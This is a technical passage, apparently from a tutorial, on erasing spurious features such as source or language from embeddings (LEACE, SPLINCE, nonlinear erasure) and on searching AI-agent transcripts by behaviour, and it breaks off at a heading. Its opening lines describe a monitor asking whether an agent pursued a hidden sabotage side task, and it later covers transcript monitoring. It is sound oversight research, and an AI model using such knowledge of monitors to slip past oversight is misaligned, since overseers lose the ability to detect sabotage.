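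False alarms were still a problem in long tasks. General questions produced too many on BashArena, so Hollinsworth and colleagues instead asked whether the agent had taken actions "towards a hidden side task", which describes the sabotage in that test. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have to ask a more general question and accept more false alarms.

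## Removing a known feature by erasing its directions

Engineers can keep style out of a probe's score by balancing the training examples. Cosine similarity has no weights to train, so balanced examples help a search engine only if its developers retrain the embedding model. Developers can instead erase the embedding directions that carry the spurious feature. This requires labels for that feature, such as whether each item is a bill or a tweet, but no topic labels.

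### Subtracting one direction

Suppose a vector v of length 1 points in the direction in which source moves the embeddings. Subtracting each embedding's projection on v gives

x′ = x − (x · v)v

In the bills and tweets example, v is (1, 0), so (3s, t) becomes (0, t) and only the topic is left.

With real embeddings, the analyst has to estimate v from labelled items. The obvious estimate is the difference between the average bill and the average tweet. An alternative is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates bills from tweets. To see how these differ, suppose source shifts both coordinates while topic affects only the second, so that each item has the vector

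(s, s + 5t)

The average bill is (1, 1) and the average tweet is (−1, −1), so the difference lies along the diagonal. Subtracting each embedding's projection onto the diagonal leaves (−2.5t, 2.5t), which no longer depends on source but keeps only half of the topic's variance. The classifier's weights are a worse choice of direction to erase here. The first coordinate separates the sources perfectly on its own, so the weights are (1, 0). Deleting that coordinate leaves s + 5t, which still averages 1 for bills and −1 for tweets.

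Iterative null-space projection (INLP), from 2020, handles such leftovers by repeating the removal. According to Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted feature, deletes the direction of its weights, and repeats this on what remains until linear classifiers can no longer predict the feature. Each round with a two-way classifier removes one dimension. In the example, a second round would delete the only coordinate left, and the topic information with it.

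A later method, RLACE, searches for the directions jointly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as an adversarial game between a linear predictor optimized to recover the feature and a transformation optimized to prevent this, which can remove only a limited number of directions.

### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) replaces this search with a formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced it in *LEACE* (2023). Let x be an embedding after centring and let z encode its source label. LEACE finds the matrix P that solves

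minimise E|Px − x|² subject to Cov(Px, z) = 0

The method changes the embeddings as little as possible, subject to the constraint that every coordinate of the edited embeddings has zero covariance with the source label. This constraint is equivalent to every source having the same average edited embedding.

Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for linear erasure. It is sufficient because, for any linear predictor and any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, replacing each item with the average of its source never raises the average loss. If those averages are all equal, the predictor gives every replaced item the same output, so it can't beat a constant guess even after the replacement.

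The solution is

P = I − W⁺QW

where W = (Σₓₓ^(1/2))⁺ and Q = (WΣₓ_z)(WΣₓ_z)⁺. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The matrix Σₓₓ is the covariance of the embeddings, and Σₓ_z is their covariance with the labels, which records how far each source's average lies from the overall average. The product works from right to left:

- W whitens the embedding, so that all directions have equal variance.
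- Q keeps only the part that lies in directions correlated with source.
- W⁺ returns this part to the original scale.
- Subtracting the result from the embedding removes it.

The coordinates of (3s, t) have variances 9 and 1, so W divides the first coordinate by 3 and gives (s, t). Only the first coordinate correlates with source, so Q keeps (s, 0). W⁺ turns this into (3s, 0), and subtracting that from the original vector leaves (0, t).

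If the feature has two equally common values, s = ±1, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − g × ŝ(x)/R²

Here g is the covariance of x with s, which is half the difference between the average bill and the average tweet. The number ŝ(x) is the best linear prediction of s from the embedding, and R² is the share of the variance of s that it explains. LEACE therefore estimates an item's source from its embedding and subtracts the corresponding shift. For the vectors (s, s + 5t), the first coordinate predicts s exactly and g is (1, 1), so LEACE returns (0, 5t). This preserves all of the topic's variance, whereas subtracting the projection on the diagonal removed half of it.

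Analysts could also equalise the averages by subtracting the mean bill from every bill and the mean tweet from every tweet, but they would need to know the source of each new item. LEACE needs source labels only for the items it is fitted on. It then applies the same matrix and constant to every embedding, including the query's.

### Clusters of bills, orders and news

Fan and colleagues tested LEACE on ten embedding models with 23 million to 560 million parameters. For clustering, they combined newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills, and executive orders, all labelled using the same set of 21 policy topics. They ran k-means with 21 clusters before and after erasing information about the source from the embeddings, and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster.

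With bills and news, purity rose for all ten models. It went from 0.38 to 0.55 for GIST-small and from 0.24 to 0.38 for E5-base, a multilingual model. Combining all three sources gave similar gains. The gains for orders and news were less even: purity rose from 0.38 to 0.53 for GIST-base, but only from 0.289 to 0.290 for E5-small. Fan and colleagues suggest that some models represent the difference between these two sources less distinctly.

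### Finding the same court case in another language

The other tests used pairs of documents about the same event. For each pair of sources or languages, the researchers pooled up to 1,024 document pairs with many unpaired documents and fitted LEACE on the whole pool. They then used each paired document as a query and checked whether its counterpart ranked first (Recall@1). The data used to fit LEACE included the queries, but the researchers gave it only the source or language labels, not the pairings.

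The largest gains were on summaries of Swiss court decisions. These are the Recall@1 scores for German and French:

| Model | Multilingual | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-small | Yes | 0.051 | 0.563 |
| E5-base | Yes | 0.178 | 0.748 |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.300 | 0.852 |
| Nomic-v2 | Yes | 0.596 | 0.767 |
| MXB-large | No | 0.033 | 0.168 |
| GIST-base | No | 0.024 | 0.142 |
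| MiniLM | No | 0.008 | 0.030 |

Erasure raised the share of counterparts that E5-base found from about one in six to three in four. Its embeddings already represented the content of the cases in a form shared by both languages, but before erasure, language determined the ranking. The monolingual models also improved, but the best of them still missed more than four counterparts in five. Erasure can only uncover a target feature that the model has already learned.

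The monolingual models did much better on French and Italian, where MXB-large rose from 0.125 to 0.632. The two languages have many similar words, so a model trained mostly on English may represent some of their content in the same way.

Erasure also helped when both documents were in English. Fan and colleagues matched summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and two legal databases, LexisNexis and Oyez. Erasure raised E5-base's Recall@1 from 0.371 to 0.737 for Oyez and Wikipedia, and from 0.188 to 0.341 for LexisNexis and Wikipedia. On news articles that reported the same event in English and another language, E5-base's Recall@1 rose from 0.466 to 0.601. Nomic-v2 started higher on the news articles and gained only about 0.01.

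Some documents benefited more from erasure than others. On the US cases, similarities changed most for short summaries that gave the legal ruling with few specific facts, and least for summaries with facts, context and quotations. This fits the linear model of similarity in the first section, because the bonus for a shared source has more influence on matching when a summary has little distinctive content.

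### Dominance predicts the gain

LEACE should help most when the erased feature accounts for much of the variance. To check this, Fan and colleagues measured the share of variance explained by the first principal component in each paired dataset. The correlation between this share and the percentage improvement in Recall@1 was 0.79.

The correlation is encouraging, but the first component may not encode the erased feature, although it did in the German and French summaries. Percentage improvement also overstates gains for models that start near zero. On German and French, MXB-large improved by about 409%, or 13.5 percentage points, while E5-base improved by 320%, or 57 points.

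If the dominant direction so often encodes the source, deleting the first principal component might seem just as good, and it needs no labels. Fan and colleagues tried this on the US court cases. For LexisNexis and Wikipedia, the Recall@1 scores were:

| Model | No correction | LEACE | First component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 0.188 | 0.341 | 0.344 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.254 | 0.384 | 0.382 |
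| MXB-large | 0.249 | 0.376 | 0.321 |
| MiniLM | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.231 |
| GIST-large | 0.305 | 0.414 | 0.300 |

Deleting the component matched LEACE for E5-base and Nomic-v2, presumably because each model's strongest direction was close to the source direction. It did nothing for MiniLM and slightly hurt GIST-large, whose strongest direction must have encoded mostly something else. LEACE uses the labels to find the source direction regardless of how much variance it explains.

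### Does erasure damage other tasks?

An eraser fitted on one collection could remove information that another task needs. Fan and colleagues tested this with MiniLM and an English version of E5-base. They fitted one eraser on bills and news, and another on LexisNexis and Wikipedia, then applied both to standard benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity. No score fell by more than 0.01, and the largest gain was 0.021.

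We would expect this result from removing one direction out of 384 or 768. It shows that the erasers are safe to apply to unrelated text, at least for these two models. They may still remove some content from the collection they were fitted on, because source and topic may be correlated there.

Deleting the first component gave surprisingly low scores on the same legal benchmarks. On one, E5-base fell from 0.915 to 0.012, whereas LEACE left it at 0.914. The paper presents this as evidence that removing components is less robust than LEACE, but doesn't explain the drop. Losing one direction seems unlikely to be the cause, since removing the top component barely changed the average scores in Ren and colleagues' tests. The near-zero scores may reflect how the researchers applied this baseline. The mixed results on the court cases are better evidence against removing components.

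Erasing language helped E5-large-instruct less on another task, finding translated sentences. Its score changed by less than 0.01 on more than half of the 28 datasets, and it didn't fall by more than 0.01 on any of them. A few scores improved a lot, one from 0.283 to 0.500.

### When there are too few items per label

LEACE can remove only features that the analyst has labelled. An unlabelled feature, such as a change in how a newspaper wrote its summaries, stays in the embeddings and may become dominant once LEACE has removed the source feature. Fan and colleagues tried generating labels automatically, but this didn't improve search.

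Labels also help little when there are many categories with few items each. In a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles, erasing the outlet gave no improvement. Erasing a feature with K categories can remove up to K − 1 dimensions, and the average of a small category contains much of the content of its few articles. If an outlet has two articles, half of each article's distinctive content goes into the outlet's average, and LEACE erases the direction of that average as part of the outlet signal. Fan and colleagues suggest merging outlets into broader groups, such as local and national newspapers.

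The number of items relative to the number of dimensions also matters. The multilingual news set had 888 articles, while three of the models produce embeddings with 1,024 dimensions. With fewer articles than dimensions, a linear predictor can generally fit every language label perfectly, even by using noise. On the articles used for fitting, LEACE then does the same as subtracting each language's average, which works. The predictor would be less reliable on new articles.

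LEACE may also help less in ordinary search. Fan and colleagues note that Huang, Yu and colleagues used it in 2024 to remove language information from multilingual retrievers, with mixed results. Fan and colleagues suggest that retrievers may already do well on benchmarks that resemble their training data, which leaves little room for improvement. They also suggest that LEACE may have a different effect when short queries are matched to long documents than in the document-to-document matching they tested. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

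### When source predicts topic

Consider again the version of the example in which 90% of the bills are about immigration and 90% of the tweets are about health care. The vectors are still (3s, t), but the average bill is now (3, 0.8) and the average tweet is (−3, −0.8), because the averages reflect the difference in topics as well as in source. The first coordinate still predicts s exactly, so LEACE subtracts (3s, 0.8s) from each vector and leaves

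(0, t − 0.8s)

The second coordinate now has these values:

| Item | Share of its source | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill about immigration | 90% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bill about health care | 10% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Tweet about immigration | 10% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Tweet about health care | 90% | −1 | −0.2 |

The topic coordinate still has the right sign, but its variance has fallen from 1 to 0.36. In nine items out of ten, the topic signal is a fifth as strong as before. Clustering is affected most, because the two largest groups are about different topics but now sit close together, at 0.2 and −0.2.

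LEACE can't avoid this loss, because it treats a difference between the averages the same way whether it comes from source or topic. An analyst can avoid it by fitting LEACE on a sample in which the topics are balanced across sources. The covariance with source is then (3, 0), and LEACE deletes only the first coordinate, even when the analyst applies it to the unbalanced collection. Texts with the same content in both forms are ideal for this. The Swiss summaries come close, since they are parallel versions of the same decisions and the researchers randomly discarded one version from some pairs. This may partly explain why erasure worked so well on them.

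### Protecting the target

If the analyst also has topic labels for a sample, these can protect the topic during erasure. Holstege and colleagues add a condition to LEACE's problem. If y is the target label, the matrix must satisfy

PΣₓ_z = 0 and PΣₓ_y = Σₓ_y

The first equation is LEACE's constraint. The second keeps the covariance between the embeddings and the target unchanged. The method uses the matrix that satisfies both while changing the embeddings least, and this matrix also has a closed form. The paper's first version calls the method SPLICE, but later work uses SPLINCE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* notes that preserving only the size of the covariance with the target would be a weaker requirement, because its direction could still change.

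In the correlated example, the covariance with source is (3, 0.8) and the covariance with topic is (2.4, 1). SPLINCE has to map (3, 0.8) to zero and leave (2.4, 1) unchanged, which gives

(2.4, 1) × (t − 0.8s)/0.36

This contains the same quantity as before, t − 0.8s, but about seven times as large. The change of scale matters when the embeddings also represent other things. Suppose each vector has a further part of length 1 for other content, and that these parts are perpendicular for any two items. A search with a bill about immigration then gives the following cosine similarities:

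| Correction | Tweet about immigration | Tweet about health care | Bill about health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.73 | −0.91 | 0.73 |
| LEACE | 0.17 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| First coordinate deleted | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| SPLINCE | 0.82 | −0.68 | −0.82 |

LEACE ranks the items correctly, but the differences are so small that a chance match in other content could reverse the order. SPLINCE separates the topics clearly, partly by enlarging the topic signal relative to everything else, which would be a drawback for a user who also cares about the other content.

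Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation after erasure makes the same predictions whether engineers use SPLINCE or any other projection that removes the same directions, because its weights can undo the difference in scale. The choice of projection matters when training penalises large weights, or when engineers leave the later parts of the model unchanged. Similarity search resembles the second case, since cosine similarity can't adjust to a new scale.

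The researchers tested SPLINCE on removing gender from embeddings of professional biographies, where gender and occupation are correlated, and on removing gender stereotypes from language models. They report that it reduced performance on the main task less than LEACE and a related method did. They didn't test it on document search. The method fails when the embeddings' covariances with source and target point in the same direction. For example, if every bill were about immigration and every tweet about health care, no linear method could remove one feature and keep the other.

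### What remains after linear erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers the loss of a linear predictor, not the accuracy of every possible rule. In the correlated example, the values left after erasure are 0.2 and −1.8 for bills, and 1.8 and −0.2 for tweets. Logistic regression can't use these values to separate the sources, because they average zero for both. Labeling every positive value a bill and every negative value a tweet is still right 90% of the time, and anyone who knows all four values can identify the source with certainty.

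Erasure also leaves differences in how each source varies around its average. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found such differences in the image model DINOv2. They trained it on a version of Waterbirds where every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. After applying LEACE to the layer 9 activations, they tested whether probes could still detect the background. A newly trained linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, not far above chance, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98.

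The activations for land and water backgrounds had the same average but spread out in different directions around it. A nonlinear probe can use this difference, and so can the rest of the network. Linear probes worked again within two layers because the layers in between had turned the difference in spread back into a difference in averages. Removing a feature from one layer therefore doesn't prevent later layers from using it. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. Fel and colleagues trained the network with LEACE in place and show that this can strengthen the nonlinear signal, so a nonlinear probe might recover less from a fixed set of embeddings.

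Similarity search doesn't involve a nonlinear probe, but the same leftover can affect it. Suppose a model represents topic in the first coordinate for bills and in the second for tweets:

bill = (2t, 0), tweet = (0, 2t)

If both topics are equally common in each source, both sources average zero, so LEACE changes nothing and the cosine similarity between any bill and any tweet stays at 0. A search with a bill about immigration ranks the other immigration bills first and gives all the tweets the same score, whatever their topic. LEACE removes the average extra similarity between items from the same source, but an item's nearest neighbours can still come from its own source. After erasure, analysts should measure again which sources the nearest neighbours come from, instead of relying on a linear probe.

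### Making the distributions match

Nonlinear erasure tries to make the sources indistinguishable in every respect, not only in their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose a method called LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection by gradient descent. It measures the difference between two sources by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k within source 1 + average k within source 2 − 2 × average k between the sources

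The function k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD is positive if items are on average closer to others from their own source, and zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer makes it easier to hide the source but loses more of the other information, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single setting is best for all purposes. Matching the distributions doesn't explicitly force the averages to be equal, so they also offer a version that applies a form of LEACE first. They report that their method removes gender and markers of race better than earlier nonlinear methods on standard text datasets, but they describe nonlinear erasure as a largely open problem.

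Matching distributions also doesn't guarantee that documents with the same meaning end up together. In the example above, keeping only the direction (1, 1) maps both bills and tweets to √2t, so the distributions match and search by topic works perfectly. Keeping only the direction (1, −1) maps bills to √2t and tweets to −√2t. The distributions still match, since both topics are equally common, but bills about immigration now coincide with tweets about health care. MMD is the same for both solutions, but pairs of documents known to have the same content could be used to distinguish them.

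### Removing background directions from CLIP

The methods described so far change the embeddings after the model has produced them. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the weights of the image and caption model CLIP, so it needs no labelled images.

The method works on attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between regions of an image. A matrix in each head determines what information the head moves. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels. Each channel reads from one direction and writes to another, and its singular value sets how strongly it does so. Setting a singular value to zero switches off that channel and leaves the rest of the head intact.

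The last four layers of the model have 4,096 of these channels, too many for people to inspect. The researchers therefore used CLIP's text embeddings to match the direction each channel writes to with a few words or phrases from a large vocabulary. One channel, for example, matched "ocean beach" and "surf culture". A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each set of phrases related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers switched off every channel that scored 3 or more.

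They tested the edited model on Waterbirds by having it choose the class description closest to each image. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random channels removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
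| Background channels removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the gain comes from choosing the right channels, not from removing any channels at random. However, removing whole heads already produced most of the gain, so the finer selection added only 2.6 points to worst-group accuracy. The test also measured classification, not which images became neighbours.

Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free. It needs no training or labels, but it does use the average embedding of a large image collection to match channels to words. It has no guarantee like LEACE's, because information about the background can still reach the final embedding through earlier layers and other parts of the network.

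The gain on Waterbirds didn't extend to every unwanted feature. A similar procedure, meant to make CLIP return safe images for unsafe text queries, raised the share of queries with the right safe image in the top ten only from 29.3% to 29.5%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3%, though it started from a different version of CLIP.

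## Choosing the features that count when searching AI transcripts

Erasure works when analysts can name an unwanted feature and label it. But people who monitor AI systems usually want to find transcripts in which a model shows a particular behavior, such as hedging, getting stuck in a loop or skipping a check. Almost everything else about those transcripts is irrelevant, including their subject, language and length and the user's writing style. Erasing all of these features would require labels for each one. It's often simpler to name the few features that should count and give the rest little or no weight.

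### How much a transcript resembles its task

General-purpose embeddings tend to group transcripts by what the work was about. A study of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents fix faults in real software, gives a sense of how strong this tendency is. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, wanted to estimate an agent's score from a small sample of tasks. They had a language model summarise what each agent did under four headings, then embedded the summaries and the task descriptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, they measured the cosine similarity between each summary and its own task, and how far this exceeded the similarity to a random task:

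| Part of the summary | Similarity to its own task | Lead over a random task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 0.714 | 0.473 |
| Task goal | 0.776 | 0.587 |
| Context explored | 0.502 | 0.314 |
| Edits made | 0.530 | 0.333 |
| Path overview | 0.468 | 0.272 |

Part of this overlap arises because the summariser read the task description and had to state the task's goal under one of four headings. But the path overview, which describes the agent's route through the problem, also resembled its own task far more than a random one. An agent that repairs a date parser has to open files about dates, so even a plain account of its steps reveals the task.

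Whether the agent succeeded had much less effect on the embeddings. Duan and colleagues compared summaries of different agents' work on the same task, measuring distance as one minus cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.143 when both agents succeeded, 0.163 when both failed and 0.158 when only one succeeded. Pairs with different outcomes were thus only 0.005 further apart on average than pairs with matching outcomes. The study doesn't report distances between summaries of different tasks, so it doesn't prove that task determines the nearest neighbours. But cosine similarity would be little help to someone searching these summaries for failed runs.

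The summaries still contained useful information about how the agents worked. When the researchers left the summaries out of the model that selected the sample tasks, the average error in the estimated benchmark scores rose from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points. A trained model could use this information because it could learn how much weight to give each part of the summary.

### A weight for each feature

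Similarity search can use weights too. If each coordinate i of an embedding represents one feature, the user can give it a weight wᵢ of zero or more and compute

sim(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ / √(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ² × Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ²)

With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary cosine similarity. Suppose a transcript has the vector (3t, h), where t is +1 for medicine and −1 for law, and h is +1 if the model hedges and −1 if it doesn't. With a weight of w on topic and 1 on hedging, the similarity of two transcripts is

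(9w × tt′ + hh′) / (9w + 1)

When topic has weight w = 1, it counts nine times as much as hedging. Whitening this example is equivalent to setting w = 1/9, which makes the two count equally. Erasing topic is equivalent to setting w = 0, which leaves only hedging. If the query is a hedged answer about medicine, any weight below 1/9 ranks a hedged answer about law above a confident answer about medicine.

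Real embeddings rarely have a coordinate for hedging, so the user needs another way to control which features count. The methods differ in who chooses the weights, whether anyone can inspect them, and how much computation a new question requires.

### Instructions, conditions and summaries

An instruction-tuned embedding model takes an instruction along with the text, such as "Represent the text by its tone". Developers train it on pairs from many tasks, each with its own instruction, so that the same text can have different embeddings for different purposes. This is the easiest method to use, but the instruction only indirectly affects how much each feature counts, and the user can't see those weights.

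The instruction may also have little effect. Jiang and colleagues instructed the model Instructor-Large to represent film descriptions for clustering by how the characters are described, but the clusters still followed genre and plot, such as war films and crime thrillers. An analyst can test an instruction on pairs of transcripts that differ only in topic or only in behaviour. Pairs that differ only in topic should have nearly the same embedding, while those that differ only in behaviour should be far apart.

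Conditional similarity measures how similar two transcripts are in a specified property (the condition), such as tone or how the model responds to an error, rather than overall. A language model could read both transcripts and the condition together, but it would have to do this separately for every pair. Embedding each transcript once for each condition takes much less compute. Embedding each transcript only once and letting the condition set the weights in the formula above takes even less, but this requires an embedding whose coordinates match features.

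Analysts can also have a language model describe one aspect of each transcript and then embed only that description, so anything the description leaves out has no effect on the embedding. Anthropic's Clio, the monitoring tool covered in the first section, worked this way in 2024, usually with a description of the topic or request. The same method could group transcripts by behaviour if the description covered only behaviour.

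However, the description can still include the topic. "The assistant hedges about a drug dose" and "the assistant hedges about a contract clause" describe the same behaviour, but an embedding model may separate them by subject. The path overviews from SWE-bench suggest that this leakage can be large. Telling the summariser not to mention the subject should reduce it. Analysts can check the result by comparing each description with its own task and with random tasks, as Duan and colleagues did. The language model must also reread every transcript for each new aspect, unless the analyst asked for that aspect the first time.

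### Counting behaviours directly

When an analyst knows which behaviours matter, a program can often count them. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 language models used tools in simulated customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or exchanging an order. They wanted to know whether some models had picked up behaviours from others, which can happen when developers train one model on another's output.

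The task is a spurious feature here too. Every agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so sharing that call isn't evidence that two agents have similar habits. The researchers treated a tool as mandatory for a task if every model that completed the task used it, and as optional if only some did. Looking up the reservation again before cancelling it, for example, is optional. They measured how often two models made the same choice about optional tools. Including the mandatory tools would have raised this agreement by an average of 12.2 percentage points for models from different developers.

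This rule depends on which models succeed. If only one model completes a task, every tool it used counts as mandatory. With two or three successful models, a shared habit can still look like a requirement. A larger and more varied set of models makes the rule more reliable.

Yang and colleagues also recorded habits such as checking the result after changing a record, retrying a tool after an error, and reusing the output of one tool in the next. They turned these into short lists of numbers and compared them by cosine similarity, so the scale of each number matters, as it does in any embedding. Suppose one agent reuses outputs in 60% of its calls and another in 20%, and both have a longest chain of three dependent calls. The vectors (0.6, 3) and (0.2, 3) have a cosine of 0.99, because the chain length is much larger than the reuse rates. Analysts who build such features have to rescale them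 or choose their weights deliberately.

To check their hand-built, combined measure of tool use, the researchers trained a Qwen model on 200 transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On this measure, the model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A general measure of similarity between tool-call graphs rose by about the same amount for Claude (0.23) and R1 (0.20). The hand-built measure therefore detected something specific to Claude that the general one missed, although the test used only one trained model.

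Another way to weight behavioural features is by how well they predict an outcome. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) describes each of 9,191 software engineering transcripts with 12 statistics, such as the number of steps, the share of steps that edit files and the longest run of identical messages. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the agent had solved the task. They then replaced each statistic with its contribution to the prediction and measured the average cosine similarity between transcripts from the same agent.

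The weighting greatly changed the result. With the weighted features, three proprietary models had average similarities between 0.77 and 0.83, while three agents based on Llama models scored below 0.09. With the unweighted statistics, rescaled to equal variance, all six agents fell between 0.28 and 0.54, and the proprietary models no longer stood out. The two versions measure different things, so neither gives the true similarity of the agents' behaviour. The weighted version counts only behaviour associated with success, and its classifier was moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.69. Banerjee and Raichura also caution that the classifier may have learned to recognise individual agents, and that all the Llama agents used the same software to run their commands.

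Even these simple statistics reflect the task. The largest Llama agent's transcripts had an average similarity of 0.071 overall, but 0.348 between repeated attempts at the same task. Step and error counts leave out the words that reveal the subject, but harder tasks still take more steps and produce more errors.

### Turning text into a list of concepts

An analyst who builds features by hand has to anticipate each behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides thousands of ready-made features with readable labels, so the analyst can use the labels to choose how much weight each feature gets. Jiang and colleagues used this idea to build what they call SAE embeddings.

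They pass each text through a "reader", the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and take its activations at layer 50. An SAE from the company Goodfire rewrites each token's activation as 65,536 values. The SAE embedding of the whole text keeps the highest value that each feature reaches on any token:

vᵢ = maxₜ aₜ,ᵢ

where aₜ,ᵢ is the value of feature i at token t. To label a feature, a language model sees ten passages that activate it and ten that don't, and describes the difference. The researchers mostly reused existing labels, which covered 61,521 of the features.

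The model that reads a transcript, here Llama, can be different from the one that wrote it. An analyst can therefore study transcripts from a commercial model without access to its activations, which an activation probe would require. But the features describe how Llama represents the text, so they can't reveal a lie that is undetectable from the text alone.

Taking each feature's maximum value across tokens keeps brief behaviours visible. If a hedging feature has a value of 5 on one token of a 1,000-token answer and 0 elsewhere, its average is only 0.005, but its maximum is 5. But a single false activation counts as much as a real one. Suppose each token has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of falsely activating a feature. The chance of at least one false activation is then about 10% in a text of 100 tokens and 63% in a text of 1,000 tokens. Long transcripts will therefore seem to contain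 more concepts, so length can become a spurious feature of SAE embeddings as well.

### Grouping maths solutions by reasoning style

For clustering, Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature is present. They compare two texts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features the texts share divided by the number that occur in either. To cluster by a chosen property, they first discard every feature whose label isn't close to a phrase that describes the property.

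Suppose transcript A has 40 features related to medicine and 5 related to hedging. Transcript B has the same 40 medical features but no hedging features, and transcript C has the same 5 hedging features plus 40 related to law. When all features count, A's similarity is 40/45, or 0.89, to B and 5/85, or 0.06, to C. If the filter keeps only the hedging features, A's similarity is 0 to B and 1 to C.

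The researchers tested the method on 1,000 solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems. They kept the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" and compared the resulting clusters with those from two other embeddings. To check the clusters, they gave a language model only the cluster descriptions and asked it to assign each solution to one of them. The last column shows how often it chose the original cluster:

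| Embedding | Clusters | Solutions reassigned correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no instruction | Time and distance; money; counting objects | 42%, 94%, 98% |
| Instructor-Large, asked for reasoning style | Time; money; counting objects | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| SAE, filtered | "First" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct solutions | 75%, 55%, 73% |

An explicit instruction to focus on reasoning style barely changed the clusters. Only the filtered SAE embeddings grouped solutions by how they were written. These clusters looked almost random in the OpenAI embedding space, so an analyst using that space would probably have missed them. They weren't arbitrary, though, because the language model could recover them at well above the one-third rate expected from guessing among three equal groups.

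The SAE clusters were less distinct than most of the content clusters, and they may not reflect different ways of reasoning. Two solutions can follow the same steps even if one uses "first" and "then" and the other uses "so". An analyst looking for differences in strategy would have to read examples from each cluster to see whether they share a strategy or only similar wording.

Jiang and colleagues also generated 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. The SAE embeddings could separate the paragraphs by any one of these, while the other embeddings tended to separate them by topic whatever the goal. Filtering worked less well on film descriptions. When the SAE embeddings sorted them into five groups by how they described the characters, the language model reassigned only 17% of one group correctly, no better than guessing.

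### Searching for a property instead of a subject

A search for a property, unlike a search for a subject, has to distinguish texts that show a behaviour from texts that only discuss it. In one test, Jiang and colleagues searched for responses in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop. OpenAI's embedding model returned a text about corrupted context memory, while the SAE method returned one that repeated "de la peur" ("of fear") over and over.

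The SAE method begins by finding features whose labels resemble the query. This step uses ordinary embeddings, which suit it because a query and a label are both short descriptions of a concept. A language model can then discard irrelevant features and rank the rest. Each text's score is a weighted sum of its values for the chosen features:

score(v) = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The temperature setting controls how evenly the weights are spread over the features. Putting nearly all the weight on the top-ranked feature gave poor results on every dataset, because individual labels are too narrow or inaccurate to rely on alone.

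The researchers built a benchmark from six collections of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 queries per collection. A language model judged which texts had each property. The baselines included embeddings from OpenAI, Gemini and Qwen (Qwen's model was given an instruction), and BM25 with search terms suggested by a language model. In the strongest baseline, a language model wrote example phrases that matching texts might contain, and OpenAI's embedding model searched for texts similar to those phrases.

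The table compares this baseline with the SAE method and with a combination of their rankings. The measure is mean average precision, which is 1 when every matching text ranks above every other text:

| Collection | OpenAI with example phrases | SAE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
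| The Pile (mixed web and other text) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE method was clearly better on three collections, about equal on two and worse on chatbot prompts. The paper's claim that SAE embeddings generally match or beat the baselines is fair, but the results depend heavily on the collection. Combining the two methods' rankings gave the best score on every collection except reasoning traces, which suggests that the methods miss different texts. The researchers chose the number of phrases and the temperature based on average performance across these same collections, so both methods may do somewhat worse on new data.

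Results for individual queries varied much more than the averages. Average precision rose from 0.129 with the baseline to 0.532 with the SAE for responses stuck in a loop, and from 0.235 to 0.810 for prompts that mix languages. But on the query for brief responses, it fell from 0.657 to 0.434. The top feature for that query had the label "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", so the SAE method also confused texts that mention a property with texts that have it.

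### Features that occur together

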